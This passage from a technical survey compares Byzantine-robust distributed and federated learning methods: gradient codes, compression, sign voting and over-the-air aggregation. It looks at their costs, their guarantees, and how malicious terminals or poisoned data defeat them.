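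| Scheme | Copying before training | Upload per round | Extra questions per round | Download per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10 GB | 100 × 4 = 400 MB | None | 400 MB |
| CRA-DL | 100 × 10 × 0.1 = 100 GB | 400 MB | None | 400 MB |
| Halving scheme | 100 × 10/9 = 111 GB | 400 MB | Up to 350 exchanges, 0.7 kilobytes | 400 MB |
| DRACO | 100 × 21 × 0.1 = 210 GB | 400 MB | None | 400 MB |
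| LAD | 100 × 100 × 0.1 = 1,000 GB | 400 MB | None | 400 MB |

The halving scheme needs 11 terminals per group to cover ten attackers. Since 100 is not a multiple of 11, this example has nine groups, one of them with a twelfth member, and each terminal holds a ninth of the data. A group shares about 111,000 samples, so 17 halvings isolate a single one. By the formulas of Hofmeister and colleagues, a contest between two terminals takes at most 2 × 17 + 1 = 35 exchanges, and ten contests take 350. The answers add up to about 5,700 bits, which is negligible, but at 50 milliseconds per exchange the waiting comes to 17.5 seconds. Groups of 20 would reduce the worst case to one contest of 37 exchanges, at the price of copying 200 GB. (Jain and colleagues, whose version covers other assignments, count whole numbers instead of bits, so the two papers' totals are not directly comparable.)

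DRACO has to use its cyclic code here, because 100 is not a multiple of 21 either. That code's messages are complex-valued, so a naive implementation would upload 800 MB. A terminal can avoid this by packing its gradient into half a million complex numbers before encoding, with the first half of the entries as real parts and the second half as imaginary parts. The server unpacks the sum after decoding.

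LAD copies the most data because every terminal stores the whole dataset. Terminals could instead download their ten blocks each round, but this would transfer 100 GB every time. The random assignment adds less than 100 bytes to each terminal's download.

In this table, the advantage over DRACO is less copying and less computation. The 48 per cent saving in traffic that Hofmeister and colleagues report does not appear, because every row has 100 terminals.

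The copying matters less the longer training runs. DRACO copies 200 GB more than plain averaging, which equals 500 rounds of uploads, and LAD copies 990 GB more, which equals 2,475 rounds. In longer runs, uploads account for more data than this extra copying, and none of these schemes reduces them.

### Compression and the spread of honest messages

A terminal can shrink its upload by adding a last step to its encoder that compresses the combined gradient. Two compression methods are common.

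Random sparsification keeps k of the d entries, chosen at random, multiplies them by d/k and sets the others to zero. If a terminal keeps two entries of (4, 1, −2, 1), it might send (8, 0, −4, 0). Each entry is kept half the time and doubled when it is kept, so the average over all choices is the original gradient. In the example with a million parameters, keeping 30 per cent of the entries reduces a message from 4 MB to 1.2 MB, plus 0.125 MB to identify the entries kept.

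Stochastic quantisation reduces each entry to one bit by rounding it at random to one of two values, a or b, with probabilities chosen so that the expected result equals the original entry. With a = −1 and b = 1, an entry of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 65 per cent and −1 with probability 35 per cent.

Both methods satisfy the same kind of bound. If C(g) is the compressed version of g, then C(g) equals g on average and

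E‖C(g) − g‖² ≤ δ‖g‖²

where E denotes the average over the random choices and δ measures the noise. For random sparsification δ = d/k − 1, which is 2.33 when terminals send 30 per cent of the entries.

This noise has little effect on an ordinary average, because the errors of 100 terminals largely cancel. It does more harm to a robust rule, whose error depends on how far apart the honest messages are. Suppose all honest terminals compute the same gradient g. Without compression, their messages are identical and any false message stands out. If each terminal then picks its own 30 per cent of the entries, the messages lie at an average squared distance of 2.33‖g‖² from g, which makes false messages harder to detect even though the data have not changed.

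A robust rule with coefficient κ can now have a squared error of about κδ‖g‖². This error must be smaller than ‖g‖² to guarantee a step in the right direction, so κδ must be below 1. With ten attackers among 100 terminals, the trimmed mean has a proven coefficient of 0.84, so the terminals would have to send at least 46 per cent of their entries. Even with the best conceivable rule, for which κ = 0.125, they would have to send a ninth.

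The problem is clearest with the coordinate-wise median. If each honest terminal sends 30 per cent of its entries, about 70 per cent of terminals report zero for any given parameter. The median is then zero, so the model doesn't change, even without an attacker.

When the data vary, compression does permanent damage. At the best setting of the model, the average gradient is zero but the individual gradients are not, so compression keeps adding noise in proportion to their length. This raises the spread from β² to (1 + δ)β², which multiplies the lasting error by d/k, or 3.3 in this case. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) includes a comparison with the same factor, listing an error of order κ(1 + δ)β² for BROADCAST, an older method that combines compression with robust aggregation.

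Compression can easily do more harm than the attack. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning at Edge* (Tao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) studies terminals whose data all come from one source, and has the server drop the longest compressed messages. Its error bound has one term proportional to the square of the attackers' share of terminals, and another proportional to the fraction of a message's squared length that compression may discard. With 10 per cent attackers and a compressor that may discard 70 per cent of the squared length, these terms are 0.01 and 0.7, leaving out constants. Both shrink as each terminal collects more samples.

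### The compressed version of LAD

Li, Allouah and colleagues extended LAD so that each terminal compresses its averaged gradient before sending it. Averaging first reduces the differences between blocks before compression amplifies them, but it does not reduce the noise that comes from the gradient the blocks share.

They reused LAD's linear regression test, now with 30 malicious terminals out of 100. Each terminal processed three blocks and sent 30 of the 100 entries in its message. The malicious terminals again multiplied their messages by −2, then compressed them as the other terminals did. The main baseline was norm thresholding, which drops the messages with the largest norms and uses no redundant data.

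When the server used a trimmed mean, compressed LAD did slightly worse than norm thresholding. It clearly beat norm thresholding only when the server first mixed each message with its nearest neighbours, as in *Fixing by Mixing*. In both cases, LAD did better than the same server rule without redundant data.

Mixing probably mattered so much because the messages contained many zeros. Among 100 messages with 30 entries each, any given parameter has about 30 non-zero values. A trimmed mean that is safe against 30 attackers drops the 30 highest and 30 lowest values, which would remove nearly all the non-zero ones. Mixing replaces each message with the average of 70 messages, about 21 of which have a non-zero value for any given parameter, so far fewer zeros remain.

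The published guarantee for compressed LAD does not cover this experiment, because its condition tightens quickly as δ grows. With three blocks, 30 attackers and the best possible rule, δ must be below 0.006, but leaving out just one entry of 100 gives 0.010. The attack was also mild, since even an undefended average would point in the right direction, at a tenth of its normal length. It favoured norm thresholding, because the false messages were about twice as long as the honest ones.

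Li, Allouah and colleagues call the extra work negligible. It triples the gradient computation, but this is small compared with the 61 copies of each gradient that DRACO would need against 30 attackers.

### Shared choices and memory

Two papers from 2025 and 2026 reduce the compression noise without copying data.

In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025) have every terminal send the same randomly chosen entries of its gradient. Compression then no longer makes terminals with identical gradients send different messages. If the server and terminals generate the choice from a common random seed, they don't have to transmit which entries were chosen.

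In RoSDHB, the server also keeps a running average of each terminal's messages and applies the robust rule to these averages. This smooths out the gaps left by the entries missing in any one round, which are most of them. For 100 terminals and a million parameters, the averages take up 400 MB at the server.

In the resulting theorem, stronger compression increases the number of rounds but not the lasting error, provided that the spread of the data has a fixed bound β². If the spread also grows with the gradient, compression and attackers worsen each other's effects. The bound on the lasting error is very large, at 216κβ² compared with 4κβ² for uncompressed gradients in *Fixing by Mixing*, and the permitted step size is tiny. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales but cannot predict the result of an actual run.

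The experiments used ten honest terminals and up to nine attackers. The attacks included "a little is enough" and one that sends a reversed version of the honest average. The baseline was Byz-DASHA-PAGE, a 2024 method in which each terminal chooses its own entries.

| Test | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, at most 10% of entries sent | Over 92.5% | About 88.5% |
| Handwritten digits, 10% of entries sent, very varied data | 93.7% | 71.9% |
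| CIFAR-10 | Over 70% | About 44% |

These are accuracies after a fixed number of rounds. RoSDHB needed more rounds when terminals sent fewer entries, and the increase was larger with more attackers, which is consistent with the theory. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the shared choice of entries, because the two methods also use memory differently.

In Li, Liu and Yi's Byz-DM21, the server and each terminal both store an estimate of that terminal's gradient. In each round, the terminal smooths its gradient over time, subtracts the estimate, and sends the largest entries of the difference. Both sides then add these entries to the estimate. As training converges, the differences shrink, and so does the compression error. The remaining error is then of order κβ², without BROADCAST's factor of 1 + δ.

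Li, Liu and Yi add that the format helps to expose attackers who send too many entries. The server can reject such messages, but an attacker who sends the permitted number of entries with enormous values passes the check, so the robust rule still has to deal with those values.

Both methods rely on the set of malicious terminals staying the same throughout. In RoSDHB, a false message stays in a terminal's running average and fades over later rounds. In Byz-DM21, it can do lasting damage because if an attacker controls a terminal's connection for one round, the server's estimate no longer matches the terminal's own, and the differences sent in later rounds do not correct the mismatch unless they resynchronise. Li, Allouah and colleagues excluded methods that rely on a terminal's history from their comparison for this reason.

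### Compression and exact decoding

DRACO's cyclic code finds false messages by checking whether all the messages fit one polynomial. Lossy compression can make honest messages fail that check. In the earlier example with four terminals, the honest messages lay on a line whose slope was the gradient sum, 4.4. Suppose all four terminals are honest but round the real and imaginary parts of their messages to multiples of five.

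| Terminal | Point | Exact message | Rounded message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.6 + 2.0i | 0 |
| 2 | i | −6.0 + 6.4i | −5 + 5i |
| 3 | −1 | −10.4 + 2.0i | −10 |
| 4 | −i | −6.0 − 2.4i | −5 |

The server's two check values, A and B, should both be zero, but for the rounded messages A is −5i and B is 5. Their ratio is −i, which is the point of terminal 4, so the server excludes that terminal, although it is honest, and calculates a sum of 5 from the other three. This uses up the server's capacity to correct errors, so a real attacker could go unnoticed.

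Even when the server identifies the right terminals, decoding can magnify the compression error. In *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding*, Ou-azzou, Kissami and Bergou (2026) prove that the error in the recovered sum is the sum of the terminals' compression errors, each multiplied by its decoding weight. They tested several codes designed to tolerate slow machines on 100 terminals that sent only the largest 5 per cent of their entries. Codes that only add up messages stayed within 0.022 of their uncompressed scores on four datasets, while codes with large decoding weights diverged.

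DRACO can work with compression in two cases, although Li, Allouah and colleagues excluded it from their compressed tests because they considered it incompatible.

One way to compress the messages is for all terminals to send the same subset of gradient entries. Ou-azzou and colleagues show that decoding still works if the compressor is linear, meaning that compressing a sum gives the sum of the compressed parts. Keeping the same 30 per cent of entries at every terminal is linear, and DRACO's code treats each parameter separately anyway. The server would recover the exact sum for 300,000 parameters per round, whatever the attackers sent, and the total upload would fall from 400 MB to 120 MB.

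The other is the repetition code with a compressor that always gives the same output for the same input. All honest terminals in a group compute the same sum, so their compressed messages also agree and the server can take a vote. The winning messages are those that honest terminals would have sent in compressed training without redundancy if each group were one terminal. This is less reliable on mixed hardware. Compression can turn a difference in the last digit into a large one, because two machines may round a value to different levels or keep different entries.

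### Shorter messages for slow terminals

Some gradient codes use extra copies of the data to shorten messages without losing information. *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* (Munim and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives a small example in which three terminals each process two of three blocks and send a vector half as long as a gradient. The server adds messages 1 and 2 to get the first half of the gradient sum, and messages 2 and 3 to get the second half. In general, with s + m copies of each block, terminals can send vectors of length d/m, and the server can still recover the sum when up to s terminals are slow. With ten slow terminals and 14 copies, each upload in the main example would fall from 4 MB to 1 MB.

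The new codes of Munim and Ramamoorthy need fewer copies because they recover the sum only approximately, through a least-squares calculation. Like the codes of Ou-azzou and colleagues, they handle stragglers but not workers that send false messages. The server treats every message that arrives as correct, so one false message that enters the calculation can shift the result by any amount.

In principle, an exact code that tolerates 2s slow terminals can also tolerate s liars. Suppose two sums are each consistent with all but at most s of the N received messages. Then at least N − 2s messages are consistent with both sums. Any N − 2s true messages determine the sum, so the two sums must be equal. By this argument, 2s + m copies would allow messages of length d/m, and with ten liars, 24 copies would reduce each upload to 1 MB.

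Compressed messages are difficult to decode. A server that tried every way of excluding ten terminals out of 100 would have to check 17 trillion combinations, so it needs a code with enough structure to locate the false messages directly. Most codes that shorten messages rely on polynomial fitting, which Munim and Ramamoorthy describe as essentially unusable with 20 or more terminals because of rounding errors.

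The halving scheme can already handle both liars and stragglers, but it sends full-length messages. With groups of 20 and ten liars, it tolerates up to nine stragglers, though the server may then have to compute ten gradients itself instead of one.

### One-bit messages

The most drastic common form of compression keeps only the sign of each entry. In signSGD with majority vote, a 2018 method, each terminal sends one bit per parameter. The server moves each parameter by a fixed step based on the majority sign. It can also send the majority signs back as one bit per parameter, so the main example needs 12.5 MB per round in each direction instead of 400 MB.

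Each attacker has only one vote per parameter, however large its false gradient. Ten attackers among 100 terminals can therefore reverse a decision only if the margin among the 90 honest votes is less than ten.

Such close votes are common late in training, when many gradients are near zero and random sampling determines their signs. If the 90 honest votes were coin tosses, ten attackers could decide the outcome for about two thirds of the parameters. They couldn't move the model far in one round, but they could push it steadily in a direction they chose.

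### Election Coding

Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, add redundancy to make honest votes more reliable. Each terminal computes gradient signs for several blocks of data and sends only the majority sign for each parameter. The server then takes the majority of the signs it receives. Messages remain one bit per parameter, and an honest terminal is less likely to send the wrong sign because its vote reflects more data.

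The paper assumes that the terminals are trustworthy and that attackers alter messages on their way to the server. The mathematics would be the same if the terminals corrupted the messages instead, because each bit the server receives is either right or wrong in both cases.

In the random version, one of two ways to assign the blocks, each terminal receives each block with a fixed probability p. Sohn and colleagues guarantee a limit on the chance that the server gets a sign wrong. With 20 per cent attackers and fairly clear gradients, that limit is below 1 per cent from 40 terminals upwards. But the guarantee requires p to be at least 2√(ln N / N) in this case, where N is the number of terminals, so with 40 terminals each one receives about 24 of the 40 blocks. DRACO needs 17 copies against the same eight attackers and recovers the whole gradient. The random version needs fewer copies than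 DRACO only from about 120 terminals upwards.

The deterministic version guarantees that the server obtains the same majority as it would without an attack, but it requires heavy computation. For 101 terminals and ten attackers, the published construction has 57 terminals each process all the blocks, and the average load is 58 blocks per terminal. A repetition code could protect the same vote with 25 copies of each block if terminals sent counts. With 100 terminals in four groups of 25, each terminal would report how many of its 25 blocks had a positive sign, which takes five bits per parameter instead of one.

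The experiments used much less redundancy than the guarantees require. Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with nine terminals, three of them malicious. The times below, in minutes, are from the version published in 2020.

| Blocks per terminal | Time to 79% accuracy | Time to 88% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sign voting) | 750 | Never |
| 2 | 352 | 609 |
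| 3 | 123 | 394 |

Terminals can reduce their computation by using fewer samples from each block. With 2.5 blocks per terminal and half the usual number of samples, the effective redundancy is 1.25, so terminals do a quarter more work than without coding. Sohn and colleagues tested this setting with two attackers among five terminals, and an effective redundancy of 1.5 with six attackers among 15. In both cases, coding improved accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points over plain sign voting. At 1.5, it also beat a coordinate-wise median of full gradients, which requires terminals to upload 32 times as much data.

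Reversing signs is a harder test here than in the full-gradient experiments, because an attacker limited to one-bit messages has few alternatives. The most harmful vote on any single parameter is the opposite of the true sign.

The tests and the random version's guarantee rely on the data being similar across blocks. When the data vary, the majority sign can differ from the sign of the sum. If three blocks have gradients of −0.1, −0.1 and 5, most of the signs are negative but the sum is positive. The deterministic code would preserve that negative majority exactly, so the model would move in the wrong direction.

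## Precoding for gradients that add up over a radio channel

In radio engineering, precoding means adjusting a signal before transmission to suit the channel. The channel weakens and phase-shifts each terminal's signal by a different amount. If every terminal corrects for its own channel in advance, all of them can transmit at the same time on the same frequency, and their gradients add up in the air. The server then receives the sum it needs without receiving any individual gradient.

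### How the signals add up

Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang (2025), in *Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, write the signal that reaches the server for one model parameter as

y = h₁p₁g₁ + … + h_N p_N g_N + z

where gⱼ is the gradient of terminal j, hⱼ is the effect of its channel, pⱼ is the factor by which the terminal multiplies its gradient, and z is noise. Both hⱼ and pⱼ are complex numbers, so they can describe a change of phase as well as a change of strength. Under the usual rule, channel inversion, each terminal measures its channel with a test signal and sets

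pⱼ = b / hⱼ

with the same b for every terminal. The channels cancel, and the server divides what it receives by bN to get the average gradient plus some noise.

Suppose two terminals have gradients of 2 and 4, neither can send a signal stronger than 20, and b = 1.

| Terminal | Gradient | Channel | Signal sent | Signal received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |

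The server receives 6 and calculates an average of 3. A larger b would make the sum stronger relative to the noise, but terminal 1 is already at its limit. The weakest channel therefore limits b for every terminal, and in many systems terminals with very weak channels skip the round.

When terminals transmit their gradients simultaneously, the upload time does not depend on the number of terminals. If a link carries a million numbers per second and the model has a million parameters, 100 terminals need one second when they transmit together, compared with 100 seconds when they take turns.

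The terminals must keep very precise time so that their signals arrive in step, and each channel must stay the same from its measurement until the transmission ends. If the phase drifts by half a turn, an honest terminal's gradient arrives with its sign reversed, as if the terminal were malicious. All the terminals must also be within range of a common receiver or a coordinated set of receivers, so the method suits a factory floor or a single mobile cell better than phones spread across a country.

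### What an attacker gains

A server that receives only the sum of the terminals' messages can't compare them with each other. It therefore can't use Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean, DRACO's vote or the halving scheme, which all need separate messages. It also can't measure the length of one terminal's message and shorten it if it is too long.

A malicious terminal can also ignore the scaling rule. In the example, terminal 2 has a good channel and uses only half its permitted signal strength. If it sends −20 instead of 10, the server receives 2 − 8 = −6 and calculates an average of −3.

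The attacker is now limited only by its transmitter. It could put any number in a digital message, but here it cannot push the received signal below −8. That limit is still loose, because honest terminals with good channels reduce their power to match the terminal with the weakest channel, and attackers do not.

### Transmitting at full power

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BEV-SGD*, propose "best effort voting", in which every honest terminal corrects the phase of its signal but transmits at full power, whatever the strength of its channel. Terminals with better channels then have more influence in any one round, but this evens out over time if channels vary at random and are equally good on average.

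Fan and colleagues show that the most damaging attack on convergence is to send the reversed gradient at full power. With small enough steps, training still progresses on average as long as the honest terminals' combined signal is stronger than the attackers'. If all terminals have equal power limits and similar channels, this requires s < N/2. Under channel inversion, the weakest of N channels sets the level for all honest terminals, and its expected power is only 1/N of the average. The condition becomes

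s < N / (1 + ½√(πN))

(Fan and colleagues state a stricter limit, without the ½, but their convergence condition leads to this one.) With 100 terminals, full power can withstand 49 attackers and inversion only ten.

Most of that gap arises because Fan and colleagues' version of inversion requires every terminal to take part. If terminals instead skip the round whenever their channel's power is below half the average, about 39 per cent do not transmit, but the others can all transmit at a much higher level. Under the same assumptions, inversion can then withstand 32 attackers out of 100, and the tolerable share no longer falls as the system grows.

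In the 2021 simulations, ten terminals learned to recognise handwritten digits. Without an attack, full power lowered accuracy by about two per cent. When a single attacker had the best channel, inversion failed but full power still converged, and the same happened with four randomly chosen attackers.

The guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee of exact recovery. It assumes that all terminals draw their data from the same source, and it ensures only that the model moves in the right direction on average. With 40 attackers among 100 terminals, the net signal is 20 per cent of what it would be without an attack.

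It also relies on attackers being unable to exceed the permitted transmit power. A terminal transmitting at 100 times that power produces a signal with ten times the amplitude, so ten such terminals would outweigh 90 honest ones.

Attackers could get around the power limit more easily by misreporting the statistics used to scale the gradients. Before each round, the terminals report the mean and variance of their gradients so that all gradients can be scaled to a standard size. The server later multiplies the received sum by the standard deviation to undo this scaling. Fan and colleagues assume that attackers report truthfully to avoid detection. But if one terminal in ten reports a variance a million times too high, the average variance rises about 100,000-fold, and the server magnifies the attacker's signal by a factor of 316. Since the terminals send their reports separately, the server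 could prevent this by using the median of the reports instead of the average.

### Groups that transmit in turn

In *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Sifaou and Li (2022) randomly divide the terminals into G groups in each round so that the server can still compare averages between groups. The members of each group transmit simultaneously in their group's time slot. The server calculates an average for each group and takes the geometric median of the G averages.

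One attacker can spoil a group's average, so s attackers can spoil s groups. The honest groups must be in the majority, which requires at least 2s + 1 groups and therefore at least 2s + 1 time slots. The table shows the effect for 100 terminals, ten of them malicious. The last column gives the factor that multiplies the gradients' variation and the radio noise in the bound on the lasting error from Sifaou and Li's theorem. This factor is ((2 − 2a)/(1 − 2a))², where a = s/G.

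| Groups (time slots) | Terminals per group | Groups spoiled on average | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | No guarantee |
| 20 | 5 | 8.3 | No guarantee |
| 25 | 4 | 8.7 | 36 |
| 50 | 2 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 5.1 |

With 25 groups, the upload takes a quarter as long as separate transmissions but 25 times as long as a single shared slot. If attackers are a fixed share of the terminals, the number of groups and the upload time both have to grow with N. With one attacker in ten terminals, grouping is always less than five times as fast as separate transmission.

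Averaging within a group also shrinks the spread of the honest messages, as in LAD but without copying any data, and the theorem does not account for this benefit. Random groups of two roughly halve the squared spread. The factor of 7.1 then multiplies half the squared spread, which is equivalent to a factor of about 3.5 on the original, compared with 5.1 for separate messages. In this system, pairing the terminals therefore halves the upload time and also tightens the part of the bound that comes from differences between gradients.

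When terminals hold very different data, Sifaou and Li have the server average a few randomly chosen group messages at a time before taking the median. In their digit test with 20 groups and five attackers, averaging three messages at a time raised a neural network's accuracy from 68 to 96 per cent. But a false message can then enter three averages, so the theorem now requires s < G/6, which allows only three attackers among 20 groups. The network did slightly better with five attackers than with none, so the attack was probably mild.

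Grouping terminals makes gradient coding possible again if the server is allowed to copy data. Suppose 105 terminals, ten of them malicious, form 21 groups of five, and the members of each group split one full copy of the data between them. The sum from any group with no malicious members is then the full gradient. The malicious terminals can corrupt at most ten groups, so at least 11 of the 21 sums agree apart from noise. Each terminal processes a fifth of the data, the same as in DRACO, but the upload takes 21 slots instead of 105.

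All these counts depend on attackers transmitting only in their own slots. The server assigns the slots but can't enforce them or tell whose signals a sum contains, so an attacker who transmits in every slot can corrupt every group's sum.

### A median without groups

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compute the geometric median of the terminals' models from simultaneous transmissions. They use the Weiszfeld algorithm, which reaches the median through a series of weighted averages. The server broadcasts its current estimate, and each terminal weights its model by one divided by the model's distance from that estimate, so outliers count for little. All terminals then transmit their weighted models and their weights at once, and the server divides the sum of the weighted models by the sum of the weights to get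 a better estimate.

Each step takes one shared transmission, however many terminals there are, but a training round needs several steps. The greater problem is that each terminal calculates its own weight. A malicious terminal whose model is 1,000 units away should have a weight of 0.001 but can claim a weight of 1. The attackers in Huang and colleagues' simulations sent false models or trained on false labels, but did not falsify their weights.

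Another approach is to count the terminals that hold each value. *Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (2025) assigns each possible value its own radio slot, and each terminal transmits in the slot for its value. The signal strength in each slot shows roughly how many terminals chose it, and the server can work out a median from these counts. If terminals round their gradients to 16 levels, the upload takes 16 slots per parameter, even with thousands of terminals. An attacker who transmits at normal power in one slot counts as one terminal. The paper's analysis does not cover attackers who raise their power, which would let one terminal count as many.

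### Sorting out suspicious terminals

Random grouping is wasteful because it scatters attackers among honest terminals. *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents FedSAC, a method in which the server tries to group the attackers together. The server computes a reference gradient from its own small, clean dataset and rejects any group whose summed gradient points in too different a direction. It raises the reputations of terminals in accepted groups and lowers those of terminals in rejected groups. In later rounds, it groups the terminals with the lowest reputations together.

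Yao and colleagues simulated 40 terminals, six of them malicious, and compared methods after equal transmission time. Their method did best with two groups, while random grouping needed five. Random grouping needed more because two random groups have only a two per cent chance of including one free of attackers, while five include 1.2 such groups on average. On CIFAR-10, sorting by reputation raised accuracy by six to seven percentage points over random grouping.

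The reference gradient removes the need for an honest majority of groups, but the server must have clean data that resemble the terminals' data. The server also needs the number of attackers. Reputations help little if the attacker can take over different terminals in each round.

*Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with attackers who want the model to work normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Each terminal first reports a few statistics about its update, such as its size relative to the model and how much of it is concentrated in the largest one per cent of entries. The half with the most trustworthy statistics transmit together. The next 30 per cent upload separately so the server can inspect their updates layer by layer, and the server excludes the rest. With 20 terminals, this takes seven transmissions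 instead of 20.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with six malicious terminals, the trigger worked about 10 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It worked 77 to 97 per cent of the time against *FedSAC*, where a carefully disguised update can go unnoticed in a group sum. But Ma and colleagues assume that terminals cannot report statistics unrelated to their real updates. A Byzantine terminal could do that, then transmit something else in the shared slot.

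### Receivers with several antennas

A receiver with many antennas can replace precoding at the terminals. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues describe a method in which terminals transmit at constant power without knowing their channels. The server measures the channels and combines the antennas' signals so that the terminals' gradients add up with nearly equal weights. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of antennas, so halving it takes four times as many antennas. The analysis assumes honest terminals, and the server still computes only an average.

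The server could instead use the same antennas to recover each terminal's message separately. Each antenna receives a different mixture of the signals, so 25 antennas provide 25 equations for every parameter. If the server knows the channels and at most 25 terminals transmit at once, it can solve for each terminal's signal. One hundred terminals would then need four time slots, compared with 25 slots for the grouping in the table, and the server could apply any robust rule or gradient code to the recovered signals. The main difficulty is noise, which grows when two terminals have similar channels.

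Spare antennas would also help against attackers who ignore their slots. If 20 terminals transmit to 25 antennas, the server has five more equations than unknowns, and an unexpected extra signal generally makes the equations inconsistent. Once the server has measured an intruder's channel, it can combine the antennas' outputs to cancel the intruder's signal.

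## What fails when data stay on the terminals

Gradient codes need several terminals to process the same data, but federated learning is designed to keep each terminal's data local. Li, Allouah and colleagues, who developed LAD, spread training over many machines to gain computing power, which they call "quite different" from federated learning, where "the training data are originally distributed across devices". Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, likewise conclude that DRACO and similar methods do not apply to standard federated learning, because the server would need the entire dataset.

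Keeping each block on one terminal protects privacy, but it also removes the evidence that a decoder uses to find false messages.

### A gradient that nobody else can check

Suppose four terminals each hold a block of data that no other terminal has, and the server receives −1.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 6.1. Terminal 4 may simply have unusual data, and then the correct sum is 4.4. Or its true gradient may be 0.1 and it may have sent a false value, and then the correct sum is −1.6. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, and it cannot use the other three to check terminal 4's because none of them depends on terminal 4's block.

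DRACO's bound gives the same answer, since tolerating s malicious terminals requires 2s + 1 copies, and a single copy therefore can't tolerate even one. Spot checks and the halving scheme don't help, because another party would need terminal 4's data to recompute its gradient.

Even if the server needs only the sum over honest terminals, it cannot determine that sum, which is 4.4 if terminal 4 is honest and −1.7 if it is not.

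### Correct gradients of false data

Suppose the terminals agree to copy their data. Three terminals hold each block, so the server can outvote one that sends a false gradient. But if the owner of block 4 hands out false records whose gradient is −38.3, all three terminals that process the block correctly compute −38.3, and the vote is unanimous. The server recovers a sum of −40 and an average of −10, the same result an attacker could achieve against plain averaging by sending a false gradient.

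A gradient code can check whether a terminal computed its gradient correctly, but not whether the data it used were corrupted. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) calls corruption of the training data "data poisoning" and distinguishes it from "model poisoning", in which a terminal alters its update. Chen, Su and Xu exclude data poisoning from their Byzantine model by assuming that the attacker cannot change stored data. This assumption is reasonable in a data centre, where the server can inspect a dataset before distributing it, but not in federated learning, where the attacker supplies part of the dataset.

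Poisoned data give an attacker less control than false messages, because the attacker has to choose the records before the terminals copy them, and the resulting gradient changes as training changes the model. The harm can still be serious. Xhemrishi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 15 terminals, five of which had relabelled their pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the model classified nearly 40 per cent of horses as deer. Every terminal computed its update correctly from the data it had, so recovering the sum of the updates perfectly would have produced the same model.

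### Why unusual data look like an attack

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error when exact recovery is impossible. Their proof uses two cases that the server cannot distinguish. In an example with ten terminals and a model with one parameter, w, eight terminals send the gradient w and the other two send w − 2.24.

- All ten terminals are honest, and two of them have unusual data. The average gradient is w − 0.447, so the best setting is w = 0.447.
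- The two unusual terminals are lying. The average honest gradient is w, so the best setting is w = 0.

The server receives the same messages in both cases at every value of w, so it has to give the same answer in both. The safest answer is halfway, at 0.224, where the gradient has size 0.224 in either case and its square is 0.05. Any other answer gives a larger gradient in one of the cases.

In general, if β² bounds the spread of the honest gradients, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

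(s/N) · β² / 4

(The same proof gives a limit on the training error. The paper puts its constant at 1/4, but the functions in the proof give 1/8.)

Neither more rounds nor more computation lowers this limit. Precoding doesn't either if each terminal encodes only its own data, because malicious terminals can run the encoder too.

Allouah and colleagues show that the lower limit can be matched up to a constant factor when liars are a small share. If the server mixes each message with its nearest neighbours, a rule with coefficient κ has a new coefficient of at most 8s(κ + 1)/(N − s), so the remaining error is also proportional to (s/N)β². With ten terminals and two liars, however, the proven guarantee for a trimmed mean is 10.7β², about 200 times the lower limit of 0.05β².

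Karimireddy and colleagues also used this argument to design the "mimic" attack, in which every malicious terminal copies the message of one honest terminal, so each false message is a genuine gradient of somebody's data. They tested it on handwritten digits with 25 terminals, five of them malicious. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the server averaged the messages in random pairs before applying its rule, a step they call bucketing.

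| Server's rule | Similar data | Data sorted by digit | Sorted, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The plain average did best only because copied gradients are never large. Centred clipping, which shortens any message too far from a reference point, did almost as well and also limits large messages. Robust rules can do harm even when nobody attacks. In another test, with 20 honest terminals and some digits much rarer than others, the average reached 99 per cent but the coordinate-wise median reached only 80 per cent, because the model trained with it learned only the common digits.

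Bucketing reduces the share of malicious terminals that a defence can tolerate, because one malicious terminal corrupts the whole pair it is placed in. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that a rule which could tolerate almost half of the terminals being malicious can tolerate only a quarter after bucketing.

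Training can avoid the lower limit if the model is large enough to fit every terminal's data at once. Some setting of its parameters then makes all the honest gradients zero, and a false message stands out more and more as training approaches that setting. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum despite the malicious terminals, and they consider the assumption realistic for large models. But the theorem also requires the honest gradients to stay close together during training. With one terminal in five malicious and a rule whose constant is 1, the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean must be less than a twelfth of the squared length of that mean. Terminals that each hold a single digit are unlikely to meet that condition early in training. A larger model also doesn't help if two users want different answers to the same input, which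 is one reason to give each terminal a personal model.

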